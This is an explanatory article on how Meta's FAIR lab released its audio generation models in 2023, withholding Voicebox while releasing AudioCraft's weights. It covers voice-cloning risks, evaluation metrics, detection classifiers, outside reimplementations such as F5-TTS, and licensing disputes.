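# Voicebox, AudioCraft and Audiobox: how Meta's FAIR lab released its audio generation models

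## Background: voice cloning and the ways to release an audio model

Audio generation models are AI systems that produce speech, music or sound effects on request. In 2023 Fundamental AI Research (FAIR), the research lab of Facebook's owner Meta, built three families of them and released each on different terms. FAIR published a paper on the speech model Voicebox but withheld the model and its code. It released the weights of AudioCraft, a collection of music and sound models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and the code can run and alter the model without its maker. FAIR offered Audiobox, which generates both speech and sound effects, through a public demo and to selected researchers. The release terms matter most for voice cloning, which is generating new speech that sounds like a particular person from a recording of that person.

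FAIR began in December 2013, when the computer scientist Yann LeCun joined Facebook as the lab's founding director, according to Fortune (2025). Its managers made openness part of its identity. For the tenth anniversary, Meta's *A Decade of Advancing the State-of-the-Art in AI Through Open Research* (2023) described the company as committed to sharing "papers, code, models, demos or responsible use guides". Joelle Pineau, then head of FAIR, said on MIT Sloan Management Review's *Me, Myself, and AI Episode 908* that there was "not a ton of secrets" because most of the lab's work was out in the open.

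Outside evidence partly supports Meta's description of itself. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, traced how developers released generative systems between 2018 and 2022. She found that large companies were moving towards closed releases, but cited Meta's language model OPT-175B as one that a large company had let others download. Meta still argues for openness, though it doesn't release every model on the same terms. Chan (2026), in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, reported that in August 2026 Meta put a permissive open-source licence on Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a personal computer, and promised developers a way to access the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2.

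### What the models take in and give out

Researchers usually divide audio into speech, music and environmental sound. *Sound Check* (Agnew, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) used these categories to sort a year of audio papers.

A speech generator turns written text into a recording of a voice reading it. An ordinary text-to-speech system uses a stock voice. A cloning system also takes a recording of someone speaking and generates the speech in that person's voice. Researchers call the task zero-shot text-to-speech when the system needs only a few seconds of a voice that wasn't in its training data. Voice conversion starts with speech instead of text and changes who seems to be speaking.

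Music generators typically take a description, such as "slow piano over soft drums", and return a clip of music. Some also accept a tune to follow. Sound-effects generators take a description such as "a dog barks as a train passes" and return audio of that scene. Neither task requires a sample of anyone's voice.

To imitate a particular person, a model needs a way to take in that person's voice, and it needs to have learned from enough speakers how voices differ. Microsoft's VALL-E, for example, was trained on 60,000 hours of English audiobooks read by about 7,000 people (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*). The user supplies a text and a three-second recording of the speaker. EnCodec, a codec (a program that compresses sound) from Meta's researchers, turns the recording into audio tokens, which are whole numbers that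 a language model can predict much as it predicts words. VALL-E then uses these tokens and the phonemes, or speech sounds, of the new text to predict the tokens that should follow. The codec's decoder turns the predicted tokens into sound that keeps the speaker's voice, and often the mood and room echo of the recording.

Music and speech overlap in singing. *Not My Voice!* (Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang, 2024) includes "Heart on My Sleeve", a 2023 song with cloned voices of Drake and the Weeknd, in its collection of incidents. A music model with no input for a voice sample cannot copy a chosen singer on demand, but someone with its weights can try training it further on that singer's recordings.

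### Three measures of quality

*Word error rate* tests whether generated speech is intelligible. A speech recogniser transcribes the audio, and the evaluator counts the words it replaced, dropped or added, then divides by the number of words in the original text. If the text is "We have to reduce the number of plastic bags" and the recogniser returns "We have to reduce number of plastic backs", one word is missing and one is wrong, so the rate is 2 out of 9, or 22%. A lower rate is better. Recognisers also make mistakes with real speech, so Wang and colleagues reported 2.2% for genuine recordings alongside VALL-E's 5.9%.

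*Speaker similarity* measures how closely a generated voice matches the intended speaker's. A network trained to verify speakers turns each recording into a list of numbers, and the score measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1. For example, the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) usually score (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 0.96, while lists at right angles score 0. Different verification networks give different scores, so a score is hard to interpret without a reference score from the same network. In the VALL-E tests, two real recordings of the same person scored 0.754 on average, VALL-E scored 0.580, and the earlier system YourTTS scored 0.337.

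Listeners barely noticed the gap between 0.580 and 0.754. They rated VALL-E's likeness at 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5 and that of real recordings at 4.5, though the test had only 40 speakers and six raters. VALL-E consists of two networks that work in turn, and another experiment in the same paper shows that the likeness depends heavily on giving the voice sample to the first. When the researchers removed that sample, the model read the text just as accurately, with a word error rate of 5.9%, but similarity fell from 0.585 to 0.236.

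Neither measure suits a thunderstorm or a string quartet. For music and sound effects researchers use the *Fréchet audio distance*, which compares a whole collection of generated clips with a collection of real ones. A pretrained network reduces every clip to a list of numbers. The evaluator works out the average (μ) and the spread (the covariance matrix Σ) of each collection, and then computes

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

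where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single number per clip this shrinks to the squared difference of the averages plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If real clips average 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and generated clips average 7 with a standard deviation of 2, the distance is 2² + 1² = 5. Lower is better, and two collections with the same average and spread score 0. A good score does not guarantee that any one clip sounds good or fits its description.

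### What people have done with speech generators

Hutiri and colleagues built a taxonomy of harms from 35 reported incidents from 2019 to 2023. They asked whether each victim was the person whose voice was copied, a listener, or someone who suffered the consequences without necessarily hearing anything. They also allowed for people whom a system serves badly or leaves out, but found no incidents of that kind. For each incident, they asked who was responsible, whether that party had created the generator or only used it, and what the motive was.

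One of their fraud cases shows why they separated these roles. The chief executive of a British energy company took a call in what sounded like his boss's voice and paid out about €200,000. The fraudsters imitated the boss's voice, deceived the executive and took the company's money. In the largest fraud on the researchers' list, a branch manager in Hong Kong paid out $35 million after a similar imitation. These are losses from single cases, and they did not estimate a total for voice-cloning fraud, so the figures don't show how common it is. Eight of the frauds, which the researchers grouped as one incident, hit older people in Newfoundland, where callers posed as grandchildren who had just been in an accident.

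Political fakes work differently because they target an audience. Two days before an election in Slovakia, a fake recording circulated in which a party leader and a journalist seemed to discuss rigging the vote. The taxonomy also covers swatting, in which callers use synthetic voices to get armed police sent to an innocent person's address.

Voice actors' complaints are mostly about companies. Beverly Standing found that a professional association that had once hired her had sold her voice to TikTok, whose users could make it read anything. Other actors had signed contracts as far back as 2005 without foreseeing that the terms would allow AI copies. Withholding a model's weights may make fraud and political fakes harder, but it doesn't help actors whose recordings are already in the training data.

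The list is limited evidence about release policy because it contains only incidents that journalists and incident databases picked up, the software is unidentified in most entries, and no Meta model appears in any. Hutiri and colleagues still drew some lessons for developers, including releasing a model with only one default voice and controlling access more tightly when a model can produce many voices.

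### What a lab can give out, and what it can take back

A lab can release the parts of its work separately. The table follows the distinctions that Solaiman drew, adapted to audio.

| What the lab gives out | What outsiders can do with it | Can the lab take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Check the method and the reported scores; rebuild the model if they have the data and computing power | No |
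| Samples | Listen to clips that the lab chose | It can delete the page, though copies may remain |
| Hosted demo | Enter their own text or recordings and keep the output, within the limits of the interface | Yes, by blocking users or closing the demo; clips already made stay in circulation |
| Access for selected researchers | Run tests that a public demo does not allow | Yes, if the model stays on the lab's servers; not reliably, if researchers download it |
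| Code | Study the exact procedure and train their own version | No |
| Weights, with code to run them | Run the model in private, study it, train it further, strip out its safeguards | No |

The weights matter most because they save outsiders the expense of training a model. A paper can still reveal much of what outsiders need to train their own. Wang and colleagues described VALL-E's architecture, named a public collection of audiobooks as the training data, used a codec that anyone could download, and trained on 16 graphics processors, which many university groups could obtain.

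A developer that hosts a model keeps control of it, but outsiders can test only its inputs and outputs and cannot examine the model itself. This limits independent research and lets the developer decide who may do it. Policy writers call the controlled version of hosting *structured access*: a developer offers a model's abilities through an interface where it can monitor use and revoke permission. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) builds on this idea with a scheme in which regulators, rather than companies, would administer the tiers of access.

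Solaiman warned in February 2023 that limiting a model's download to selected people was unreliable, because researchers share files with colleagues and the developer cannot monitor the sharing. She still thought the restriction had some value.

### Early 2023

Microsoft's researchers described VALL-E in January 2023 and acknowledged that others could use it to impersonate a speaker or fool voice identification. Outsiders received the paper and a page of recorded examples, *VALL-E Family*, labeled "for research demonstration purposes only". Microsoft wrote there that any real-world version should include a way to confirm that speakers approve the use of their voices, and a detector for synthetic speech. It called the successor, VALL-E 2, purely a research project and said it had no plans to put the model in a product or widen public access.

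Meanwhile the start-up ElevenLabs had opened a test version of a commercial cloning service, which needed little more than a minute of clean recording. At the end of January, users of the forum 4chan posted clips of celebrity voices, including one that sounded like the actor Emma Watson reading from *Mein Kampf*. Vice found a link to the service in a post that collected many of the clips, which suggested that they were made with it but did not prove that each one was. ElevenLabs acknowledged a growing number of misuse cases and said it could trace any generated audio to a user. AFP's *AI voice tool 'misused' as deepfakes flood web forum* (2023) reported that some forum members claimed the firm had already banned them. By 1 February, the company had announced that free users would no longer be able to create custom voices, according to an update to The Verge's *4chan users embrace AI voice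 clone tool to generate celebrity hatespeech* (2023). Because ElevenLabs hosted the service, it could tighten the rules within days, but it could not recall the clips.

Meta had no such option with LLaMA, the language model it announced that February. Meta let approved researchers download the weights, and within days the full model appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. In a US Senate letter (2023) dated 6 June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and ranking member of the subcommittee on privacy and technology, told Mark Zuckerberg that Meta should have foreseen this and seemed to have made no meaningful assessment of the risk. They conceded that open models help researchers find flaws and keep a few large firms from dominating the field. But they argued that a company can correct a model it hosts, while a released one stays available to criminals permanently. They noted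 that LLaMA would write a note in which someone's son begs for money, a request that ChatGPT refused. Such a note would resemble the Newfoundland fraud if it were read aloud in a cloned voice.

Experts told VentureBeat that the letter threatened open-source AI just as Congress was turning to regulation, and Meta reaffirmed its commitment to open science. The senators had also asked Meta whether it had considered keeping models behind an interface and whether it had any guidelines for deciding that a model should not be public. They requested answers by 15 June 2023, the same month FAIR presented Voicebox.

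## Voicebox: a speech model described but withheld

Meta announced Voicebox on 16 June 2023, one day after the senators' deadline. *Voicebox* (Le, Vyas and colleagues, 2023) described a speech model that learned only to fill in a missing stretch of a recording. A user can make the model clone a voice, change a word or remove a dog's bark by choosing which stretch to leave blank.

### How the model fills a gap

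FAIR trained Voicebox on recordings paired with transcripts. It masked part or all of each recording and had the model rebuild the missing sound from the full transcript and any sound that remained. The mask covered the whole recording in 30% of cases and between 70% and 100% of it in the rest, so the model learned to work from short samples of a voice.

The model works on spectrograms, which are charts of sound energy by frequency and time. FAIR used 100 frames per second with 80 numbers in each, so ten seconds of speech becomes 80,000 numbers. Generating speech takes four steps:

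1. A pronunciation program turns the transcript into phonemes.
2. A small network called the duration model predicts how many frames each missing phoneme should last, using the timing of the speech around the gap.
3. The main network, the audio model, takes the masked spectrogram and one phoneme label per frame, and generates the missing frames.
4. A vocoder turns the completed spectrogram into a playable waveform.

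For example, if the three phonemes of "cat" last 8, 15 and 10 frames, the audio model receives the first label 8 times, the second 15 times and the third 10 times, and the word lasts 0.33 seconds. Because timing is separate, a user can also keep the original timing and change only the voice, which helps when the speech must match a video.

### Flow matching

People can read a sentence aloud in many ways, so there are many acceptable ways to fill a long gap in a recording. Researchers designed most earlier infilling models as if each gap had one right answer, and Le and colleagues wrote that such models could typically fill gaps of only up to a second. Voicebox instead uses flow matching, a training method in which a network learns the direction to move random noise so that it becomes realistic data. Starting from different noise produces a different reading of the same text.

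For each training example, FAIR took a real spectrogram x and random noise x_0 of the same size. It picked a time t between 0 (all noise) and 1 (practically all data) and blended the two:

x_t = (1 − (1 − σ)t)x_0 + t·x

The network receives this blend, the time, the phoneme labels and the unmasked sound. It has to predict the direction

x − (1 − σ)x_0

where σ is a tiny number, typically 0.00001. Take a single number from the spectrogram and treat σ as 0. If the noise is −1, the data is 3 and t is 0.25, the blend is 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 3 = 0, and the target direction is 3 − (−1) = 4. Moving from 0 at speed 4 for the remaining 0.75 units of time ends at 3, which is the data. If the network predicts 3.5 instead of 4, its squared error is 0.25, and training adjusts the weights to shrink such errors. FAIR counted only the errors on masked frames because this gave better results.

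To generate speech, a program starts from pure noise, gets a direction from the network, moves a short way along it and repeats. FAIR ran the network 32 times per clip by default but found that fewer than ten runs could give very high quality. The straight path from noise to data makes so few runs possible. In a smaller experiment with eight runs, the flow-matching model had a word error rate of 2.2%, against 42.3% for a diffusion model, an older kind of generator that also starts from noise but follows a more complicated path.

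FAIR also used *classifier-free guidance*, which makes the output follow the text and the surrounding sound more closely. The network predicts one direction with those inputs and one without them, and the program exaggerates the difference:

(1 + α) × (direction with inputs) − α × (direction without inputs)

If the two predictions are 4 and 3 and α is 0.7, the result is 1.7 × 4 − 0.7 × 3 = 4.7. The network has to run twice at each point, which doubles the computation.

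### From filling gaps to cloning voices

To clone a voice, the user gives Voicebox a short recording, its transcript and the new text. The model treats these as one utterance with the end of the audio missing, and generates the missing part. In training, the missing audio and the audio around it came from the same recording, so the model learned to continue in the voice it is given. Like VALL-E, it also copies the recording's mood and room noise. Le and colleagues acknowledged that a user can't take the voice from one sample and the emotion from another.

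For editing, Voicebox fills a smaller gap in the recording. To replace a word, the user changes it in the transcript and masks only the frames where the new word goes. To remove noise, the user masks the affected frames and leaves the transcript unchanged. When FAIR added loud noise to half of each test recording, a speech recogniser got 41.2% of the words wrong. After Voicebox regenerated the noisy half, the error rate fell to 2.0%. Demucs, a dedicated noise remover, reduced it only to 32.5%, but it had neither the transcript nor the location of the noise.

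### Training data and results

FAIR trained an English model on 60,000 hours of audiobooks transcribed by speech-recognition software. It trained a second model on 50,000 hours of audiobooks in English, French, German, Spanish, Polish and Portuguese, although English made up more than 90% of that collection.

The main English test followed VALL-E's, with three-second voice samples. Listeners rated quality and likeness from 1 to 5.

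| | Word error rate | Similarity to original sample | Similarity to reprocessed sample | Listeners: quality | Listeners: likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 2.2% | 0.754 | – | 3.98 | 4.01 |
| YourTTS | 7.7% | 0.337 | – | 3.27 | 3.19 |
| VALL-E | 5.9% | – | 0.580 | – | – |
| Voicebox | 1.9% | 0.662 | 0.681 | 3.78 | 3.71 |

Voicebox's error rate is lower than that of real speech, but Le and colleagues cautioned that a lower rate does not necessarily mean better quality. Meta advertised similarity scores of 0.681 for Voicebox and 0.580 for VALL-E, but these compare the generated speech with a voice sample that each system's own vocoder or codec has processed. The researchers wrote that such scores are not comparable between systems with different vocoders. A better comparison is similarity to the original recordings in a related test, where the models continued an utterance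 from its first three seconds. Voicebox still scored higher on that measure, with 0.593 to VALL-E's 0.452.

Meta claimed that Voicebox was up to 20 times faster than VALL-E. That figure applies to Voicebox's fastest setting, which runs the network twice without guidance and generates ten seconds of speech in about 0.31 seconds. When it ran the network 64 times, Voicebox was 4% slower than VALL-E.

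VALL-E has no listener ratings in the table because its model was unavailable. FAIR also had to build its own copy of VALL-E to time it, and got VALL-E's score of 0.452 from its developers. Withholding a model makes it harder for other researchers to compare their work with it, and FAIR created the same difficulty by not releasing Voicebox. Le and colleagues presented Voicebox at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS later that year with the same headline results.

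### The announcement

Meta AI wrote in *Introducing Voicebox* (2023) that it was withholding the model and code "at this time" because of "the potential risks of misuse". It shared audio samples and the paper, and spoke of balancing openness with responsibility. It didn't explain what would have to change for it to release the model.

FAIR's researchers were a little more specific in the paper's ethical statement, where they recognised the risks of "a model capable of generating speech in the style of arbitrary people". The concern is voice cloning, but neither document mentions fraud or fake recordings of politicians. A reporter pointed out in The Independent's *Meta reveals new ‘Voicebox’ AI that is too risky to release* that Meta had named no specific harms. In *Introducing Voicebox*, a newsroom post for a wider audience, Meta suggested that visually impaired people could one day hear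 friends' messages in those friends' voices, but mentioned neither misuse nor the decision to withhold the model.

The Stack raised the possibility of fraud with a cloned chief executive's voice, and contrasted Meta's decision to withhold Voicebox with Mark Zuckerberg's commitment to open-source AI. The words "too dangerous to release" come from a TechRadar headline, *Meta says its new speech-generating AI tool is too dangerous to release*, not from Meta. TechRadar's computing editor welcomed the caution but doubted that Meta would withhold the model for long, since shareholders would want to know how much money it could make. Meta had recently open-sourced another multilingual text-to-speech model, according to a report on cur.at.

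### How well the classifier worked

Meta AI also said that FAIR had built a "highly effective" classifier to distinguish genuine speech from Voicebox's output. The classifier is a small neural network that scores short windows of audio and averages the scores. FAIR trained it on genuine recordings and on versions of them in which Voicebox had regenerated 30%, 50% or 90% of the phonemes. FAIR then ran two tests in which guessing would be right half the time.

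| Share of speech masked | Accuracy against original recordings | Accuracy against real speech passed through the same vocoder |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 70.4% |
| 50% | 100% | 80.9% |
| 90% | 100% | 90.7% |

The perfect scores are less impressive than they look because all of Voicebox's output passes through a vocoder, while an original recording doesn't. Le and colleagues found that a classifier could just as easily separate original recordings from real speech that had only been passed through the vocoder, and concluded that it was most likely recognising the vocoder's traces. The second test removes that clue by putting the real speech through the vocoder too.

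Lightly edited recordings are the hardest to detect, and a forger may need to change only a few words. With 30% of the speech masked, the classifier missed 32% of the generated clips. The published precision implies that it also flagged about 27% of the real ones. If 100 out of 10,000 such clips were edited, the classifier would catch 68 and wrongly flag about 2,700 genuine clips, so only about one in 40 flagged clips would be edited. Le and colleagues attribute the weaker results to averaging, because most windows in a lightly edited clip are genuine and outweigh the rest.

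FAIR did not test the classifier on other models' output. A forger could use another vocoder, or paste only the generated word into the original recording so that the rest carries no traces. The 100% score does not show that the classifier would detect either kind of forgery. Meta's list of what it shared that day included the paper describing the classifier but not the classifier itself. Outsiders could copy the design, but they had no Voicebox output to train it on apart from the published samples.

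Huang, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Undetectable*, tested edited speech more thoroughly. Since Meta had released neither code nor weights, they had to build their own Voicebox. They used it to change each sentence's meaning by altering a word or name. Their 17 listeners found these edits harder to spot than ones made by cutting and pasting speech.

Software did much better than the listeners. One detector, built on a network pretrained on a large amount of real speech, reliably recognised edited clips even when the genuine clips had also passed through the vocoder. It still worked on compressed and noisy audio, though loud noise made it much worse at locating the edit. Three other detectors often recognised edited clips but were poor at locating the edits. The detectors had been trained on edits from the same rebuilt model, so these results are weaker evidence of how well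 they would detect edits from unfamiliar generators.

### How outsiders rebuilt the model

Attempts to reproduce Voicebox began on the day of the announcement. The GitHub account SpeechifyInc opened a repository that day and last updated it three days later, with all five items on its to-do list unfinished, according to Ecosyste.ms' catalogue entry *Meta-voicebox*. A developer known as lucidrains got further with *Voicebox - Pytorch*, an independent version of the code. Contributors reported that training worked, but users have to train the model themselves.

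By February 2024, Microsoft had a full model that closely followed FAIR's design, described in *Making Flow-Matching-Based Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech Laugh as You Like* (Kanda, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained it on LibriLight, the public audiobook collection used to train VALL-E. LibriLight has no transcripts, so they made their own with off-the-shelf speech recognition. FAIR had acknowledged that a model trained on audiobooks might handle laughter and casual conversation poorly. The Microsoft researchers trained their model further on about 460 hours of speech containing laughter, so that users could make a cloned voice laugh at a chosen moment. *Laugh Now Cry Later* (2024) extended this approach to crying and credited Voicebox as the first zero-shot text-to-speech system to use this form of flow matching.

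By June 2024 outsiders had nearly matched the original Voicebox's scores and simplified its design. *E2 TTS* (Eskimez, Wang and colleagues, 2024), also from Microsoft, removed the phonemes and the duration model. The system takes ordinary letters and adds filler symbols until the text is as long as the audio. For a 33-frame recording of "cat", the input is the three letters and 30 fillers, and the network infers the timing. Listeners compared the speech with real recordings on a scale from −3 to 3, where 0 means equally natural. Microsoft's rebuilt Voicebox scored −0.78 and E2 TTS scored −0.14 with the same training data. Microsoft published samples and its test set but did not announce a release of the weights.

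Chen, Niu and colleagues (2024) did release their model, *F5-TTS*, and its code that October. The team, mostly from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, kept the infilling task and the letter-and-filler input, and added a component that processes the text before the model combines it with the audio. Training on about 95,000 hours of public English and Chinese recordings took just over a week on eight graphics processors.

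| Model | Published | Weights | Word error rate | Similarity to original sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voicebox | June 2023 | Withheld | 1.9% | 0.662 |
| Microsoft's rebuilt Voicebox | June 2024 | No release announced | 2.1% | 0.658 |
| E2 TTS | June 2024 | No release announced | 2.0% | 0.675 |
| F5-TTS | October 2024 | Released | 2.4% | 0.66 |

The teams used different test sentences and the F5-TTS team used a different speech recogniser, so small differences between their results mean little. On another English test, listeners rated F5-TTS's similarity to the speaker's voice at 3.89 out of 5, compared with 3.91 for real recordings.

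F5-TTS is also fast. Chen and colleagues observed that the early steps of flow matching settle which words the speech contains, while later ones add detail, so they took smaller steps at the start. By default, the program is at time t = 1 − cos(πu/2) after a fraction u of its steps, so halfway through the steps it has covered only 29% of the path. In its faster setting, F5-TTS made ten seconds of speech in about 1.5 seconds on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. A later paper, *Towards Flow-Matching-based TTS without Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025), builds guidance into the training target, so the network no longer runs twice at each step.

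People who downloaded F5-TTS can keep using it, so open voice cloning in 2026 is at least good enough to come close to a real speaker in listening tests. It is also popular, judging by stars, or user bookmarks, which measure interest but not quality or misuse. In February 2026, SourcePulse's *voicebox-pytorch* page listed 54,000 stars for GPT-SoVITS, an open tool that clones a voice from a few samples, and 668 for lucidrains' Voicebox code. The page also reported that lucidrains now recommends E2 TTS instead.

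### Whether withholding helped

The best argument for withholding Voicebox is that Meta could not have taken back a release, as the LLaMA leak had recently shown. FAIR's results also showed that its classifier was unreliable on partly edited speech. Withholding the model also kept a much better cloning tool away from people who couldn't train one. YourTTS, which FAIR could obtain and test, scored only about half as high as Voicebox on similarity. Sixteen months passed before anyone could download a comparable infilling model, F5-TTS.

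However, the paper contained nearly everything capable groups needed to reproduce the model. It gave the network's size, the training settings and the kind of data, and Microsoft came close to the original scores within a year. Good open voice cloning also didn't depend on Voicebox's design. Chen and colleagues also tested CosyVoice, an open model from earlier in 2024 that mainly predicts audio tokens one after another. It matched F5-TTS's similarity score of 0.66 but had a higher word error rate, 3.6%. Fraudsters already had other options in June 2023, when commercial services such as ElevenLabs offered voice cloning.

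The delay probably kept Voicebox-quality cloning from some people for about a year, but no one has measured whether it prevented any fraud. It also slowed people working on defences. Huang and colleagues had to train a copy of Voicebox before they could begin, and published their detection results 19 months after the announcement. In their ethics statement, Chen and colleagues called for watermarks and a detection model, while making the F5-TTS weights available to everyone.

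## AudioCraft: music and sound models released with their weights

FAIR released the weights of MusicGen, a model that turns written descriptions into music, about a week before Meta announced that it was withholding Voicebox. The lab created the public code repository on 8 June 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, and the FAIR researcher Gabriel Synnaeve shared the link on 10 June, as Silicon Republic's *Meta now has an AI model that can create music from text* (2023) reported. Anyone with a suitable graphics card could run the model, but FAIR had not yet published its training code, according to ETCentric's *Meta’s MusicGen AI Works with Language and Song Prompts*.

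On 2 August Meta released the full AudioCraft collection: MusicGen, a sound-effects model called AudioGen, an improved version of the codec EnCodec, and training code. Meta wrote in *Open sourcing AudioCraft* (2023) that researchers could now train such models on their own data "for the first time".

### How MusicGen works

*Simple and Controllable Music Generation* (Copet, Kreuk and colleagues, 2023) describes MusicGen, a language model that predicts audio tokens instead of words. EnCodec produces these tokens from audio sampled 32,000 times per second. It turns every 640 samples into one frame, giving 50 frames per second. Each frame consists of four tokens, one from each of four codebooks. A codebook is a learned list of 2,048 entries, and a token is an entry's number on that list.

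The four tokens describe the same moment with increasing precision, because each codebook corrects the error the previous ones left. Suppose entries were single numbers and EnCodec had to store 7.463. The first codebook might supply 7, the second 0.5, the third −0.04 and the fourth 0.003. Real entries are long lists of numbers, but they add up in the same way.

Choosing one of 2,048 entries takes 11 bits, since 2¹¹ = 2,048. A second of music therefore takes 50 × 4 × 11 = 2,200 bits. The same second as uncompressed 16-bit audio takes 512,000 bits, about 230 times as many.

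Thirty seconds of music contain 30 × 50 × 4 = 6,000 tokens. A language model that predicts them one by one needs 6,000 steps. Predicting all four tokens of a frame at once cuts this to 1,500, but then the model chooses the second token without knowing the first, which it is supposed to correct. FAIR's solution was to delay each stream of tokens by one step:

| Step | First token of | Second token of | Third token of | Fourth token of |
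|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | frame 1 | – | – | – |
| 2 | frame 2 | frame 1 | – | – |
| 3 | frame 3 | frame 2 | frame 1 | – |
| 4 | frame 4 | frame 3 | frame 2 | frame 1 |

In step 4, for example, the model chooses the second token of frame 3 when it already knows the first, which it chose in step 3. The delay adds only three steps at the end, so 30 seconds take 1,503. Copet and colleagues compared the three methods on the smallest version of the model and found that the delay cost almost nothing in quality:

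| Method | Steps for 30 seconds | Fréchet audio distance | Listeners' rating out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token at a time | 6,000 | 0.86 | 79.7 |
| One-step delay | about 1,500 | 0.96 | 79.7 |
| Four tokens at once | 1,500 | 2.58 | 72.2 |

T5, a pretrained network, turns the user's description into lists of numbers that MusicGen takes as input. At each step, MusicGen picks at random from the 250 most likely tokens, weighted by probability, so the same description can produce different pieces. EnCodec's decoder then turns the tokens into sound.

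One version of MusicGen also accepts a tune, taken from another recording or hummed by a person. A program removes the drums and bass, charts how strongly each note sounds over time, and keeps only the strongest note at each moment. FAIR simplified the chart because early versions of the model often used the full one to reconstruct the original recording. Listeners rated the match between the given tune and the generated one at 72.9 out of 100, compared with 64.4 for a model that received only text. The simplified chart leaves out the sound of the voice, so MusicGen can't use it to imitate the person humming.

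### Training data and the listening test

FAIR trained MusicGen on 20,000 hours of music that Meta owned or had licensed. The collection consisted of 10,000 of Meta's own tracks and 390,000 instrument-only tracks from the stock libraries Shutterstock and Pond5. MusicGen comes in three sizes, with 300 million, 1.5 billion and 3.3 billion weights.

In the main listening test, the largest MusicGen model scored 84.8 out of 100 for quality. MusicLM, a Google model that outsiders could try only through a demo, scored 80.5. The two nearly tied on how well the music fitted the description, at 82.5 and 82.4. At least five online workers rated each clip. Google's demo produced only instrumental music, so Copet and colleagues restricted the test to 40 instrumental examples, leaving singing untested. The MusicGen model they tested also differed slightly from the one released to the public.

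### Removing the vocals

Before training the public models, FAIR removed vocals from the data. It first used the tracks' tags, then ran the recordings through HT-Demucs, a program that separates singing from instruments, and kept only the instruments. Meta lists this step under "Mitigations" on the *MusicGen* model card and states that the model cannot generate realistic vocals. It doesn't name the risk it meant to reduce, but a model with this limit can't convincingly imitate a singer.

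MusicGen can also continue an existing recording, much as VALL-E does when it clones a voice. The missing vocals make the public MusicGen less suited to voice cloning, because it was trained on instrumental music and receives only a general description. VALL-E was trained on speech and receives the phonemes it has to pronounce.

Meta attributes the public models' worse Fréchet audio distances to this change. The scores come from MusicCaps, a collection of described music clips that Google's researchers published with MusicLM:

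| Size of model | Model in the paper | Public model, trained without vocals |
|---|---|---|
| 300 million weights | 3.1 | 4.88 |
| 1.5 billion weights | 3.4 | 5.14 |
| 3.3 billion weights | 3.8 | 5.48 |

This doesn't necessarily mean that the instrumental music got worse. Some MusicCaps clips contain singing, so a model without vocals will differ from the collection however good its instruments sound. The measure also didn't match listeners' judgments in the original tests. As the model got larger, the distance increased, but so did the quality rating, from 78.4 to 84.8.

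Another FAIR experiment suggests that removing vocals from the training data lowered quality only a little for listeners. Copet and colleagues trained a small and a medium model without vocals, and both had a distance of about 5 on MusicCaps, but listeners still rated them at 84.7 and 86.1. A small model trained on the full data scored 85.0 in a separate test. Scores from different tests are only roughly comparable, since the small model had scored just 78.4 in the main one, but the ratings don't show a large drop in quality. The clear drawback is that users can't generate songs with convincing singing.

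### AudioGen and speech

AudioGen works much like MusicGen but generates sound scenes such as "sirens and a humming engine approach and pass". In *AudioGen*, Kreuk, Synnaeve and colleagues (2022) trained the original model on about 4,000 hours of audio from ten collections of sounds. They mixed pairs of clips and joined their descriptions so that the model would learn to combine sounds that hadn't appeared together in the original clips. The model still confused the order of events, and might not distinguish a dog barking before a bird sings from a dog barking while a bird sings.

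The researchers also removed every clip with the word "speech" in its tags or caption. They said they did this to balance the dataset, because speech was the most common category, and did not give the risk of impersonation as a reason. The filter would miss a caption such as "a man talks while a car starts", and Kreuk and colleagues wrote only that they had omitted most of the speech. Because of this omission, AudioGen "often generates unintelligible speech". They treated this as a flaw and suggested adding more speech data.

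The version Meta released in August 2023 is a new model with 1.5 billion weights. FAIR trained it on the same data, but with ten-second clips instead of five-second ones and without the mixing. Meta again warns in its *AudioGen Model Card* that the model can't produce realistic vocals. AudioGen also doesn't accept a transcript, so it is a poor tool for faking what someone said. It could still generate convincing background noise for a fake made with another program.

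### Open code, restricted weights

Meta argued that few people could experiment with other audio generators because they were complicated and "not very open". It said that releasing AudioCraft would give everyone equal access and help researchers find ways to limit bias and misuse. Telangana Today's *Meta releases AI-powered music generator ‘MusicGen’* (2023) quoted a June post in which Felix Kreuk said FAIR was releasing MusicGen "for open research, reproducibility, and for the music community".

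Meta released the code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell it with very few conditions. The weights are under the CC-BY-NC 4.0 licence, which lets anyone use and adapt them with credit, but not for commercial purposes. Meta adds in the model cards that users should not build the models into applications without assessing the risks first. It did not release the training music.

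Meta called all this "open sourcing", and critics objected. InfoQ's *Meta Open Sourced AudioCraft, its Text-to-Music Generative AI* (2023) reported that commenters on the forum Hacker News had pointed to the non-commercial clause. The clause conflicts with point six of the Open Source Definition, which forbids licences from excluding any field of activity, including business. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition, had made a similar complaint about Meta's language model Llama 2 in *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, accusing Meta of confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". Silicon Republic's *Meta shares suite of AI tools to generate music and audio* (2023) connected that dispute to AudioCraft.

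InfoQ suggested that Meta restricted the weights because it had trained them on licensed music. This is InfoQ's inference, not Meta's explanation, but it is plausible because Shutterstock and Pond5 sell music to the kind of customers who might otherwise use MusicGen. FAIR's Joelle Pineau gave broader reasons for Meta's licences in an interview with The Verge. According to It's FOSS's *Open Source Definition for AI Models Need a Change* (2023), she said Meta had to weigh the benefits of sharing against the possible costs to its business. She also argued that ordinary software licences don't suit models that learn from large amounts of other people's data, and that they give users and developers little protection against copyright claims. Stefano Maffulli, the Open Source Initiative's executive director, agreed that AI needed new licensing terms but wanted to keep the main principles of open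 source.

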